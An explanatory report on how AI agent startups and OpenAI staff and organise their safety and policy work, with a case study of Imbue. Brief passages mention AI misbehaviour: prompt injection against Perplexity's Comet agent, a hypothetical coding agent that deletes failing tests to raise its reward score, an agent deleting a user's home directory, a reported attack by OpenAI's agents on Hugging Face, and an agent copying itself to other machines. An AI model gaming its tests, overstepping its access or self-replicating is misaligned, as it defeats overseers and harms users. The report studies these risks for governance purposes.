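# Safety Teams and Policy Roles at AI Startups Building Autonomous Agents

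## The companies, and what their safety and policy staff do

Startups that build autonomous AI agents mostly employ engineers and researchers to make the agents more capable, which is called capability research. Some also employ people to work on safety or policy. A safety team's main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's AI systems could do. People in policy roles write rules for how the AI may behave or be used, study how AI should be governed, or deal with governments.

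How much such jobs matter depends on factors such as who manages the safety staff and whether those staff can delay a release. Startups publish little about either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as small research companies and grew into two of the largest AI developers, publish far more, so most of the detailed evidence comes from them. It is unclear whether that evidence applies to a company of forty people.

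### What an agent is, and why safety work starts before release

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Researchers have no agreed technical definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, declined to propose one and set four tests instead, and a product had to pass all of them:

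1. It does most of a task on its own, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
2. It accepts a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, and reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself. (A tool call is a request to other software, such as a search engine or a file system.)
3. It has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as converse.
4. It copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

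The third test matters most for safety. Harm from a chatbot often requires a person to act on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, but an agent can run the code itself.

An agent can also affect outside systems long before any customer has it. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks. The model issues commands that run on real computers, software scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Developers normally isolate these computers from the outside network in what is called a sandbox, but if the sandbox has a gap, an agent in training can reach the same systems as a released one. Testing carries the same risk, because finding out whether an agent can break into a server requires giving it the means to try.

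OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems the company found while using one of its own agents. The model, which was trained for long-running tasks and was in limited internal use, failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows the whole course of an agent's actions before restoring limited access. According to OpenAI, a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company is describing its own failure and repairs, so its account is fairly credible about the tests having missed something, but less credible about how well the repairs work.

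Whether internal use counts as deployment depends on the definition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe enough, defines deployment as "releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks". By that definition, a company that sets an agent to work on its own servers has deployed it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. It applies the company's risk assessment to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

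Discovery Loop, a startup that the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, had 43 people and $1.2 billion by December. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that it had already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure, and had shared early results with a small group of companies. A safety process that begins at public release would not yet have started there. Dean's post discusses hiring but mentions no safety or policy role. This is weak evidence that the company has none, since a funding announcement may not cover all staff. The figures come only from the company, and CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* attributes them to the same post.

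### The companies

What a startup's safety staff can do depends partly on whether the company trains its own models or buys them.

A startup that trains its own models controls the training data, the scoring and the finished model, and can change the model if it misbehaves. Generally Intelligent, now called Imbue, said it trained both large models and many smaller agents, and intended to develop their capabilities "while interrogating their failures and safety".

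A startup that builds agents on a model bought from another company writes the software around that model. It decides which tools the agent may use, when the agent must ask for approval and what the company records, but it usually cannot retrain the model or look inside it. This arrangement is common. Nearly all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Much of such a product's safety therefore depends on staff at the company that developed the model, who cannot foresee every way customers will use it.

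The startup Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Once the user starts a task, the agent carries it out without stopping for approval. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to attack Comet by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on reducing such attacks, but no published safety tests of Comet itself and no testing by outsiders.

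The word neolab applies to companies on both sides of this division, since it describes a company's founders and funding. A neolab is a recently founded, heavily funded AI research company, often started by researchers who left a large developer. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* adds that such companies aim at long-term technical breakthroughs. In practice, most neolabs that work on language models intend to train their own. Investors fund neolabs well before they have anything to sell. Flapping Airplanes, which looks for ways to train models with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion without a product on the market, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. The same article mentions Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June 2026 to develop autonomous AI systems.

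Estimates of how many neolabs exist range from 29 to 119. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Business Standard, October 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 companies, founded over two years, that have raised $23 billion between them. Researchers and investors quoted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* put the number "in the dozens" in January 2026. Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs and co-led Discovery Loop's round, counts more than 40 companies and $40 billion over three years. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024 in a report that the Chinese site 新浪科技 (2026) carried under the title *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool").

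Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a neolab. Leonis includes companies working on robotics, AI for science and world models, which are systems that learn to predict how an environment will change. Average funding per company is about $790 million in both The Economist's count and Leonis's, so the two seem to differ mainly in which companies they include.

Singh's article reports that fewer than 35% of The Economist's 29 neolabs, so ten at most, had released a commercial offering. Only slightly more than half had published any code, often as a research demonstration. Outsiders can test a product or read code, but for the other companies they have only the company's word, which is the main reason public evidence on neolabs is so limited. The survey by Staufer and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it includes only agents that the public can use.

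Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks and remains safe. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that the company has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI still had no product in July 2026 and expected to have ten times its computing power within twelve months. SSI says it intends to keep safety ahead of capability, but it has released no system on which anyone could check this.

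Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has gone further towards the market. Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026) lists two products: Tinker, a service for customising models, and Inkling, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer cannot recall weights once other people have copies, so any safety checks have to come before release. The company also grew from about 30 people to between 140 and 169 in a year. Safety arrangements that worked for 30 people, who can all know what the others are training, probably needed rethinking by the end of that year.

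### Safety tasks and policy tasks

Job titles are a poor guide to what safety and policy staff do, but their tasks are easier to tell apart. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Kind | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Alignment research: making a system's actions match what people intend | A researcher trains an agent to stop and ask when an instruction is ambiguous |
| Safety | Capability testing: finding out what dangerous things a system is able to do | A tester checks whether an agent can break into a practice network |
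| Safety | Safeguards against misuse | An engineer builds a filter that blocks requests for malware |
| Safety | Security: protecting the company's systems and its agents from attackers | An engineer stops hidden text on a web page from steering the agent |
| Safety | Incident response | An engineer on call cuts off an agent that has begun deleting the wrong files |
| Policy | Rules for model behaviour and use | A writer drafts the rule that an agent must ask before it spends a user's money |
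| Policy | Governance research | A researcher proposes a way for outside auditors to check a developer's claims |
| Policy | Government relations | A staff member answers a legislator's questions about a draft bill |

The tasks are connected. For example, a policy writer drafts the rule about spending money, an alignment researcher trains the model to follow it, and a tester measures how often the model does. If the company buys its model, it mostly skips the training, and an engineer has to enforce the rule outside the model by adding an approval button before the payment.

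Alignment research is also the hardest of the tasks to distinguish from capability research, since an agent that does what its user meant is more useful. Some companies design the whole system around alignment. Singh mentions Conjecture, a startup that has investigated an architecture called Cognitive Emulation, which is meant to limit a system's capabilities and make it reason in ways that people can understand and control.

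Capability testing has the most settled form because large developers have written it into safety frameworks, the published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared three frameworks in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks provided for tests during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting development if the company's protections fell short. OpenAI's first framework assigned the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team, which was to examine the limits of a model's capability, run evaluations and write up the results. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers, however skilled, can draw out all the capabilities that internet users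 collectively will after a model's release. A company therefore has to include a safety margin in its danger thresholds.

This work takes people, and a startup has few. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It starts with preliminary, low-cost tests and reserves a separate set of measures for frontier models. That seems a sensible way for a small company to save resources, as long as someone there is responsible for running the tests and noticing when they are no longer enough.

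New laws have given policy staff a good deal more paperwork. OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as an explanation of how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Whoever writes such a document needs to know both what the law requires and what the testers actually do.

### Four choices, and how to judge them

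A company that creates these jobs has four choices to make. The first is who does the work: a specialist, a capability researcher with an extra duty, or one person who covers both safety and policy. The second is whom safety staff report to. If they report to the head of research, they are close to the experiments, but they assess work that their own manager wants to see succeed. The third is what the person in the job can stop, since someone who can delay a training run has a very different job from someone who can only advise against it. The fourth is whom policy staff report to. A policy writer who reports to the lawyers may well do different work from one who reports to the chief executive.

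All four choices concern the procedures a company has set up rather than safety outcomes, meaning harm, unauthorised actions by agents, or failures that somebody caught in time. Impressive procedures don't guarantee good outcomes, and a company with hardly any may avoid bad ones by luck.

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight aspects of safety for each of 30 agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only one with all eight documented. It is also one of eight agents they list as having known incidents or reported security concerns. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus tied for last, with one aspect documented each. Of the two, only the Manus agent is on the list of incidents and concerns.

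The survey shows that a full set of documents is not proof of a safe product, though documentation may still be useful. Popular agents attract more security researchers, who then find more faults, and a company that reports its own failures looks worse on a list of known faults than one that doesn't. The survey also used only public information and did not test how the agents behave.

Failures caught in time are even harder to count. OpenAI's paused model was at least partly such a case, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI chose to publish. There is no public record when a startup's only safety engineer quietly stops a bad training run, or when nobody at a startup was checking for problems.

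## One person for both safety and policy: the case of Imbue

Imbue, a San Francisco startup formerly called Generally Intelligent, makes one employee responsible for both safety and policy. Outsiders can trace the job from its advertisement to its current holder using material the company has published since 2022, but they can see only part of the work.

### From a job listing to a head of policy and safety

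Kanjun Qiu and Josh Albrecht founded the company, then called Generally Intelligent, in 2021 and launched it publicly in 2022. It announced the launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers care about AI risk. It also released Avalon, a free simulator in which academics could train agents by trial and error. The company hoped they could use it to study how agents generalise and fail without producing skills that carry over to the real world. It was hiring engineers and also people for "some non-engineering safety related roles".

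An early version of Generally Intelligent's website listed 13 people, none with a safety or policy title. But the company described its current work as building core capabilities and developing frameworks to govern them, so someone was presumably responsible for governance.

Imbue's careers page once listed an opening for an "AI Policy & Safety Researcher". The only public record of it seems to be a short post on the blog timboucher.ca, in which the blogger praised the company for welcoming research applicants from fields such as psychology and policy and for not requiring an advanced degree. The post does not include the duties, so it is unclear whether the company wanted someone to test agents, write policy, or both.

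Matt Boulos became head of policy and safety in March 2023, according to The Org's *Matt Boulos*, a third-party career profile. He has a law degree from Harvard and held a fellowship in computer science and political science at MIT. Before Imbue he founded a company that made course-registration software, ran operations at a customer-identity firm and started a legal helpline for teenagers. The profile includes no earlier job in AI research or model testing. Whether he answered the listing is not public.

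Imbue's team page, *We build tools that put software under your control*, had 30 entries in June 2026. Nineteen were under "Engineering" and one was under "Research". Boulos was the only person under "Policy & Safety".

His title varies between sources. His Lawfare contributor page, *Matt Boulos*, lists him as "Head of Policy". Qiu used the same title when she introduced him on Imbue's podcast, in the episode *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, but the episode's written introduction describes him as leading policy and safety. The shorter title is not evidence that he has given up his safety role.

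### Safety as good engineering

Imbue's *Our approach to safety* sets out the company's theory of safety. The page's "last updated" date is June 2026, but the text is older, since Imbue cited it in a 2023 submission to the US government.

Imbue argues that bridges, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors are very safe despite their complexity because engineers understand the principles behind every component and design for safety from the beginning. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, so Imbue wants to develop one. It also wants to build agents that are "interpretable by construction", so that researchers can understand an agent's goals and plans and foresee the side effects of its actions.

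In its 2023 funding announcement, Imbue said its agents would reason in natural language and take their goals entirely from the end user. Reasoning in natural language would let an engineer read the plan and spot a bad step, but only if the written reasoning actually drives the agent's actions. Imbue does not appear to have published a test of that. Taking goals entirely from the user doesn't help when the user wants something harmful, or when a prompt injection redirects the agent.

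According to the same announcement, safety comes from engineering, understanding and regulation, and the company worked on all three. Engineers and researchers already cover the first two, so regulation is the obvious job for a separate safety employee. This division is an inference, but it fits Boulos's visible work.

The comparison with aircraft also supports a different kind of safety job. Aviation rules require airlines and maintenance firms to keep a formal, staffed safety function, however well the manufacturer designed the plane. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a LessWrong essay by a security specialist at a software company, uses this example to argue that safety work continues after a product leaves its builders. At an agent startup, someone would still have to test whether the design works as claimed, plan for its failure and investigate accidents.

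Boulos himself has doubts about safety by design. In *We need legal protections from AI's risks*, an op-ed for The Hill, he argued that nobody can make AI inherently safe, any more than they can power drills or cars. He wanted lawmakers to hold developers above a certain threshold strictly liable for misuse, even without negligence. His view and the company's statement can both be right, since a well-designed drill can still injure someone. But if he is right, even a company with good designs needs someone to deal with the consequences when they fail.

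### What the role has visibly produced

Imbue's most detailed policy document is its 2023 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked how to hold AI companies accountable. In Imbue's *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, the company made several demands that would have cost it something:

- Developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, and should not release powerful ones if they can't.
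- Government or third-party evaluators should have access to the systems themselves.
- Regulators should be able to shut down systems that break the rules.

Imbue's submission opposed licensing AI systems and creating a new federal AI agency, at least for now, arguing that such measures would favor established companies. Imbue was a new entrant, so this position also served its own interests. The submission doesn't name its author, but Boulos, who had been in the job for about three months, probably contributed a lot to it.

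In 2024 Imbue supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. The venture-capital association NVCA (2024) opposed the bill because of its ambiguous standards and severe penalties, and warned that startups might leave the state. Supporting it was a fairly independent position for a startup that depends on venture capital. The bill never became law, and Senator Scott Wiener's office calls his later bill, SB 53, passed in 2025, the country's first AI safety law.

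In its letter, Imbue also called itself "proof that all frontier model developers can implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive", according to the excerpt on the campaign page *Support for SB 1047*. The excerpt does not describe the practices.

In October 2025 Imbue helped found the Agentic Futures Initiative, an industry group that aims to educate lawmakers about agents. *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (Boulos, 2025) lists the other members as Anthropic, Intuit and four smaller companies. Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor, in *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC*, that the lobbying firm Aquia Group organised it. Boulos told Semafor that he hoped for common protocols, like those of the early web, so that small startups as well as large companies could build agents. In its NTIA comment Imbue had warned governments not to defer to industry on AI policy. Joining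 an industry group doesn't contradict that warning, but the warning now applies to Imbue too.

Boulos has also given public talks and discussed AI's dangers with Qiu on the podcast. She sorted them into four groups: more power for people or AI systems that would do harm, a shift of power from labor to capital, a declining ability to resist automated systems, and the psychological damage of living without power. The capability tests described earlier mainly cover the first group. Imbue's idea of safety is much wider and includes much that other companies would call economic or social policy.

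### Nothing public on tests, releases or incidents

No public document shows who at Imbue tests its agents for dangerous behavior, who can hold back a release or who responds when an agent does damage. Imbue's safety statement doesn't name a responsible person, a required test or a condition for release. Boulos's reporting line is not public either, though at a company of thirty people he presumably has easy access to the founders.

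Imbue said in its NTIA comment that it developed safety principles in-house and was drafting some to share, but it does not appear to have published them. The podcast's introduction credits Boulos with shaping "the responsible development of AI coding tools", which suggests some internal role but does not describe it. On his personal site, Boulos lists three outward-facing areas of work: explaining how technological power differs from other kinds, designing laws to address its concentration, and advising policymakers.

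Boulos may do internal safety work, but such work is seldom made public, so the public record offers little evidence of how much he does, if any.

### From training models to making tools

The safety work Imbue needs has changed since it hired Boulos. When it raised $200 million in 2023, the company was training its own models with more than 100 billion parameters on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It built coding agents for its own use and did not then intend to turn them into products.

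Two years later, Imbue released Sculptor, a desktop application for running several coding agents at once, initially built around Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Show HN*, the Hacker News launch thread, Albrecht (posting as thejash) said Imbue had moved away from training models from scratch because other developers had released so many good open models, but that it had still trained some of its own.

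Anthropic does most of the testing and protection of Sculptor's underlying model. Imbue's own safety problems now mostly concern what the agent can reach on the user's computer, and whether the software still contains the agent when the model changes. Imbue's *Changelog* (2025) lists twelve versions of Sculptor between 30 September and 15 December 2025, slightly more than one a week. During that time Imbue added support for two new Claude models, either of which could have behaved differently inside the same software.

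The original safeguard was a container, a closed-off environment with its own file system. Albrecht gave the example of Claude Code deleting a user's home directory. Inside a container, the same mistake would normally destroy only the container's files. He presented containers as a way to let agents run without constantly asking for permission.

By 2026, Imbue's *Sculptor* product page described a different arrangement, in which each agent works in its own Git worktree, a separate folder holding a working copy of the project. Imbue calls this "isolated by default", and it does keep agents from overwriting one another's edits. But a worktree alone doesn't stop a program from reading or deleting files elsewhere on the computer, and the page doesn't mention containers. Users may still have other protection, such as Claude Code's permission prompts, so the change doesn't show that Sculptor became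 unsafe. A safety employee ought to review this kind of change before release, but it is unknown whether anyone outside the engineering team did.

Incidents are also harder for Imbue to detect when the software runs on the customer's machine. The 2025 versions of Sculptor sent logs to Sentry, an error-tracking service that can reveal crashes. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder may not crash, and Imbue would probably learn of the mistake only if the user complained.

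Imbue has since added more tools. According to AI Engineer's *Beyond the Prototype*, a conference page with a company profile, it shifted in 2026 towards smaller teams working on several open-source projects. One of them, Latchkey, handles credentials for agents, so a fault in it could give an agent unauthorised access to a user's accounts. Another, Vet, is meant to catch coding agents' mistakes. Because the code is open, outsiders can look for faults, which partly provides the outside evaluation Imbue asked for in 2023, though no one may do so. Imbue's one safety employee now has several products to follow.

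### The case for and against one accountable person

The best argument for having one person handle both safety and policy is that everyone knows whose job it is. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* calls for a directly responsible person in every organisation that adopts AI. If safety is everyone's job at a startup, an engineer who notices something odd may not know whom to tell, or may assume that a colleague is already dealing with it.

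A single employee can also join a project early, while the design is still easy to change, and at a company of thirty can usually speak to the founders without going through several managers. Combining safety and policy work helps too, because someone who has watched an agent get around a safeguard can tell a legislator which proposed tests would detect this. A startup that can't afford two specialists may be able to hire one person for both jobs.

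Without one person in both roles, a startup this size may have nobody specifically responsible for safety or policy. NeoCognition, a startup building agents that learn on the job, announced $40 million in funding in April 2026. Like Imbue, NeoCognition (2026) links safety to understanding, in its case the agents' understanding of the environments they work in. Its announcement mentions no safety or policy post and doesn't tell customers whom to contact about a dangerous agent. As with Discovery Loop, not mentioning a post is weak evidence that none exists, and one of NeoCognition's investors credits the founders' research team with work on safety.

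The most serious objection to the combined post is that one person can't provide a second opinion on their own work. Under US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on financial models, which the LessWrong essay offers as a precedent, different people build and validate a model, and internal auditors provide a further check. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" from informed people who are objective about the model. The essay adds that a small bank may scale these controls down but not eliminate them. A startup's only safety employee can challenge the engineers but has no one to review their own work or cover for them during a holiday.

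Comparing Imbue with typical security teams by headcount is misleading. Imbue has one safety person among thirty employees, against the essay's figure of 1 to 1.5 full-time security staff per hundred, but that person also handles policy and can't be both tester and reviewer.

The combined job also creates a conflict of interest. An employee who has told legislators that the company's safety practices are robust would find it awkward to discover that they aren't. Even an honest employee would have this problem, because people look less hard for evidence against what they have said in public.

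One person's time is also limited. The table shows an invented week for the only safety and policy employee at a 30-person startup that builds a coding agent on a bought model. The startup releases a new version every week, about Sculptor's pace in late 2025. The hours do not describe Boulos's actual schedule.

| Task | Ordinary week (hours) | Week with a legislative deadline (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
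| Testing the new version, including attempts to escape its safeguards | 10 | 4 |
| Reviewing planned features with engineers | 6 | 3 |
| Following up users' reports of harm or near misses | 5 | 3 |
| Updating rules for use and answering customers' safety questions | 4 | 2 |
| Reading bills, drafting comments and meeting officials | 8 | 22 |
| Talks, articles and industry groups | 4 | 4 |
| Meeting the founders and administration | 3 | 2 |
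| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

Internal safety work (the first four rows) takes 25 hours in the ordinary week and 12 in the deadline week. If a proper test of the new version takes eight hours, the employee has time for it in the ordinary week but not in the deadline week. The company then has to delay the version, release it half-tested or find someone else to finish the test.

When one person handles both safety and policy, the policy work tends to come first because outsiders set its deadlines. A legislature won't move a hearing to suit a startup's release schedule, and an official will notice if a promised comment never arrives, but a skipped safety test may have no consequences for months.

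One remedy would be a part-time deputy, which would take little engineering time. If the startup had 19 engineers, as Imbue did in June 2026, each working 40 hours a week, four hours of one engineer's time would be about half a percent of the total. In the hypothetical deadline week, those four hours would be enough to finish the test. The deputy should be someone who didn't write the code being tested. This would still fall well short of an independent safety function, but the testing would no longer depend on whether the policy person had time for it.

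## Whether safety researchers work inside or outside the capability research group

Imbue has one safety employee, so it has little to organise. A company with several can leave safety to the capability researchers instead of forming a separate team, put a safety team under the head of research, or have the team report directly to the chief executive or the board.

Safety work is integrated if capability researchers do it themselves, or if safety researchers report to the head of research. It is independent if safety researchers report to someone else, so that the people who assess a model don't work for the person in charge of building it.

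### How each arrangement handles the same fault

Suppose a startup spends eight weeks training a coding agent. The training software rewards the agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. At the start of week three, the agent begins deleting the tests it can't pass, which raises its score. The company has a saved copy of the agent from the end of week two.

If there is no separate safety team, the researcher running the training will probably be the first to see the score rise, and can correct any flaw in the scoring the same day, losing only a few hours of work. But that researcher wants the score to rise, and nobody else has the job of asking why it did.

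If a safety team answers to the head of research, one of its members may be watching the training run and might spot the deleted tests by the end of week four. Going back to the saved copy would then discard two weeks of training. The head of research, who promised the founders an agent by week eight, decides whether to do that.

If the safety team answers to the chief executive, it may not see the agent until the researchers hand it over at the end of week eight. The head of research can't stop the team from reporting what it finds. But going back at that point would set the project back six weeks, so the chief executive will be tempted by a quicker fix, such as a filter that stops the agent from deleting test files but doesn't correct its tendency to cheat.

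Companies vary, and an independent team could see the agent from the first day if the chief executive insisted. The table shows what tends to happen without special arrangements.

| | No separate safety team | Safety team under the head of research | Safety team under the chief executive or board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety agenda | The founders and the researchers on each project | The safety lead, within the head of research's priorities | The safety lead, with the chief executive or board |
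| Who allocates computing power | Whoever runs the project | The head of research, who also has capability experiments to run | The chief executive or board, though the research group may run the machines |
| When safety staff first see a model | During design, since they are also its designers | During training | Near the end of training or after it |
| Where it fails | Nobody looks for evidence against the design | The head of research can overrule the team or leave it short of computing power | The team finds problems late, or researchers stop telling it things |

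### Companies without a visible safety team

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to declaring safety and capability research a single job. Its website said, "We approach safety and capabilities in tandem, as technical problems to be solved," as quoted by Nolan in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (2025). The company also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible.

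One reason to combine safety and capability research is that both may depend on how well models generalise. Sutskever thinks one of the most basic problems with current models is that they generalise far worse than people do, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?"). Poor generalisation limits what a model can do, and it also makes the model less safe. An agent that has learned not to delete a user's files may fail to apply the lesson to a customer database. If the same research would fix both problems, dividing it between a safety team and a capability team makes little sense.

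SSI's intention to keep safety ahead of capability is harder to reconcile with this arrangement. Somebody would have to measure how capable and how safe the models are, and slow the capability work whenever it got ahead. SSI does not appear to have said who does this, or how. The Israeli business newspaper Globes put SSI's staff at over 50 in August 2026, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, but SSI's public information doesn't show whether any of them work only on safety. 凤凰网 reports that for two years the company published no research and its website held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. A company could work "in tandem" and still have a separate safety team, so placing SSI in this category is an inference from a few sentences.

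SSI's business model, with one product and no regular releases, is meant to protect it from haste so that its researchers can "scale in peace", as the company puts it. But Globes reported estimates that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides backs SSI, said in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month.

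SSI does not appear to have released the model or any safety document by December 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether SSI held the model back out of caution, it ran into technical trouble, or Baker was wrong about the date.

The model's rumoured design would be difficult to assess under any arrangement. Globes describes speculation that it updates its own weights as it reads, so it keeps learning in use. Safety staff normally test a finished model, but after a month with a customer, this one would differ somewhat from the version they had tested. The AI consultant Uri Eliabayev told the newspaper that constant learning might change the model's nature unexpectedly. The researchers who invented the learning method would understand that risk best, but they would also have the strongest motive to believe they had solved it.

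At Conjecture, the startup behind Cognitive Emulation, a separate team would have even less to do, because limiting what the system can do is itself the research project. Singh explains that such designs are appealing because testing can reveal failures but can't prove that every serious one is gone. Someone still has to check that the limits hold in the system as built, and a researcher who has spent years on the design is a poor choice. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that Singh also mentions, is looking for safety mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse before deployment. If it succeeds, outsiders could do some of the checking.

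Lilian Weng ran OpenAI's safety systems group until she left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A founder can raise a safety problem without going through a manager, but also has an unusually large stake in the company's success and can't attend every meeting at a company with well over a hundred employees. Thinking Machines does not appear to have published how it organises safety work at that size.

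### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly. In late 2023 it divided the work partly between current and future models. Safety Systems dealt with the misuse of existing models and products, and Superalignment worked on future models that might surpass people, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* ("OpenAI's head of safety has left the company"). The Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities.

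Superalignment began in July 2023 with Sutskever as one of its two leaders. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six board members, so he could speak for the team when the company set research priorities and when the board supervised the chief executive. But the team's access depended on him personally. He took part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, regretted it within a week, and lost his board seat after Altman returned.

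Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Nolan reports that Leike said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders and accused them of putting products before safety. Leike was not a neutral witness, but he had co-led the team and knew which of its requests had been met.

OpenAI had also promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. This amount was fixed, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the whole promise would equal only 2% of it. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much the team received, but Leike said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The team lasted ten months, so more than three years of the promise remained.

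A promise of computing time for safety work is more reliable if the safety team controls the machines, or if someone outside the research group checks how much time the team receives. Otherwise the head of research can honour the promise in principle and still put the team's experiments at the back of the queue whenever a big training run is due.

From September 2024 to February 2026, OpenAI also had a Mission Alignment team, a small group meant to keep the whole company to its stated mission. In *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* ("OpenAI dissolves the team that deals with rogue AIs"), the Italian news agency Adnkronos treats the closures of Mission Alignment, Superalignment and AGI Readiness as part of a gradual dismantling of research on long-term risks. That may be right, but closing a team doesn't show that its work stopped, because the staff may continue it elsewhere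 in the company.

In July 2026 OpenAI placed all its safety teams under one research executive, Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS reported these details, citing Wired, which saw the memo.

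With the merger, OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years, as Stan noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). It is unclear whom Heidecke had reported to before. The merger was not a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which began just after Wired reported the memo.

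In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's duties among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (Dent, 2026). Adnkronos reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. A month earlier, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had noted that OpenAI still employed a head of preparedness.

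OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* the day after the article appeared and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

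OpenAI and the Financial Times both say that senior people are each responsible for one kind of risk. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which is a smaller disagreement than the headlines suggest.

This matters because, as Constantin argues, there may no longer be a single team that assesses the combined risk from an agent's abilities. For example, an agent might be fairly good at breaking into servers and improving its own code. The cyber specialist and the self-improvement specialist might each find it just below their danger threshold, though together the two abilities could let it copy itself to another company's machines and improve itself there. Jain may well compare the specialists' findings, but she also runs the rest of safety. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether anyone below her compares them full time. No further change in the reporting line had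 become public by December 2026.

Heidecke was one of several people to leave around this time, along with the ethics chief, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. They may have left for reasons other than the reorganisation. ETV Bharat also lists commercial executives who left or changed jobs that year, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, so some of the turnover probably had little to do with safety.

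### What OpenAI hires safety researchers to do

Job listings give a better idea of integrated safety work than organisation charts do. In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising a job titled *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* on its Agent Safety team, which is part of Safety Systems and covers training, measurement and oversight of agents. The researcher would search past incidents for failures, turn them into tests and training data, and work closely with the capability teams to get the fixes into large training runs. The pay was $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity, which few small startups could match.

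Applicants did not need experience in safety or alignment. That makes it easier to find people who understand how developers train large models. A researcher who has built agents may also know especially well how agents cheat. But it also means some of the safety team may have been capability researchers until recently and could share the assumptions of the people whose work they examine.

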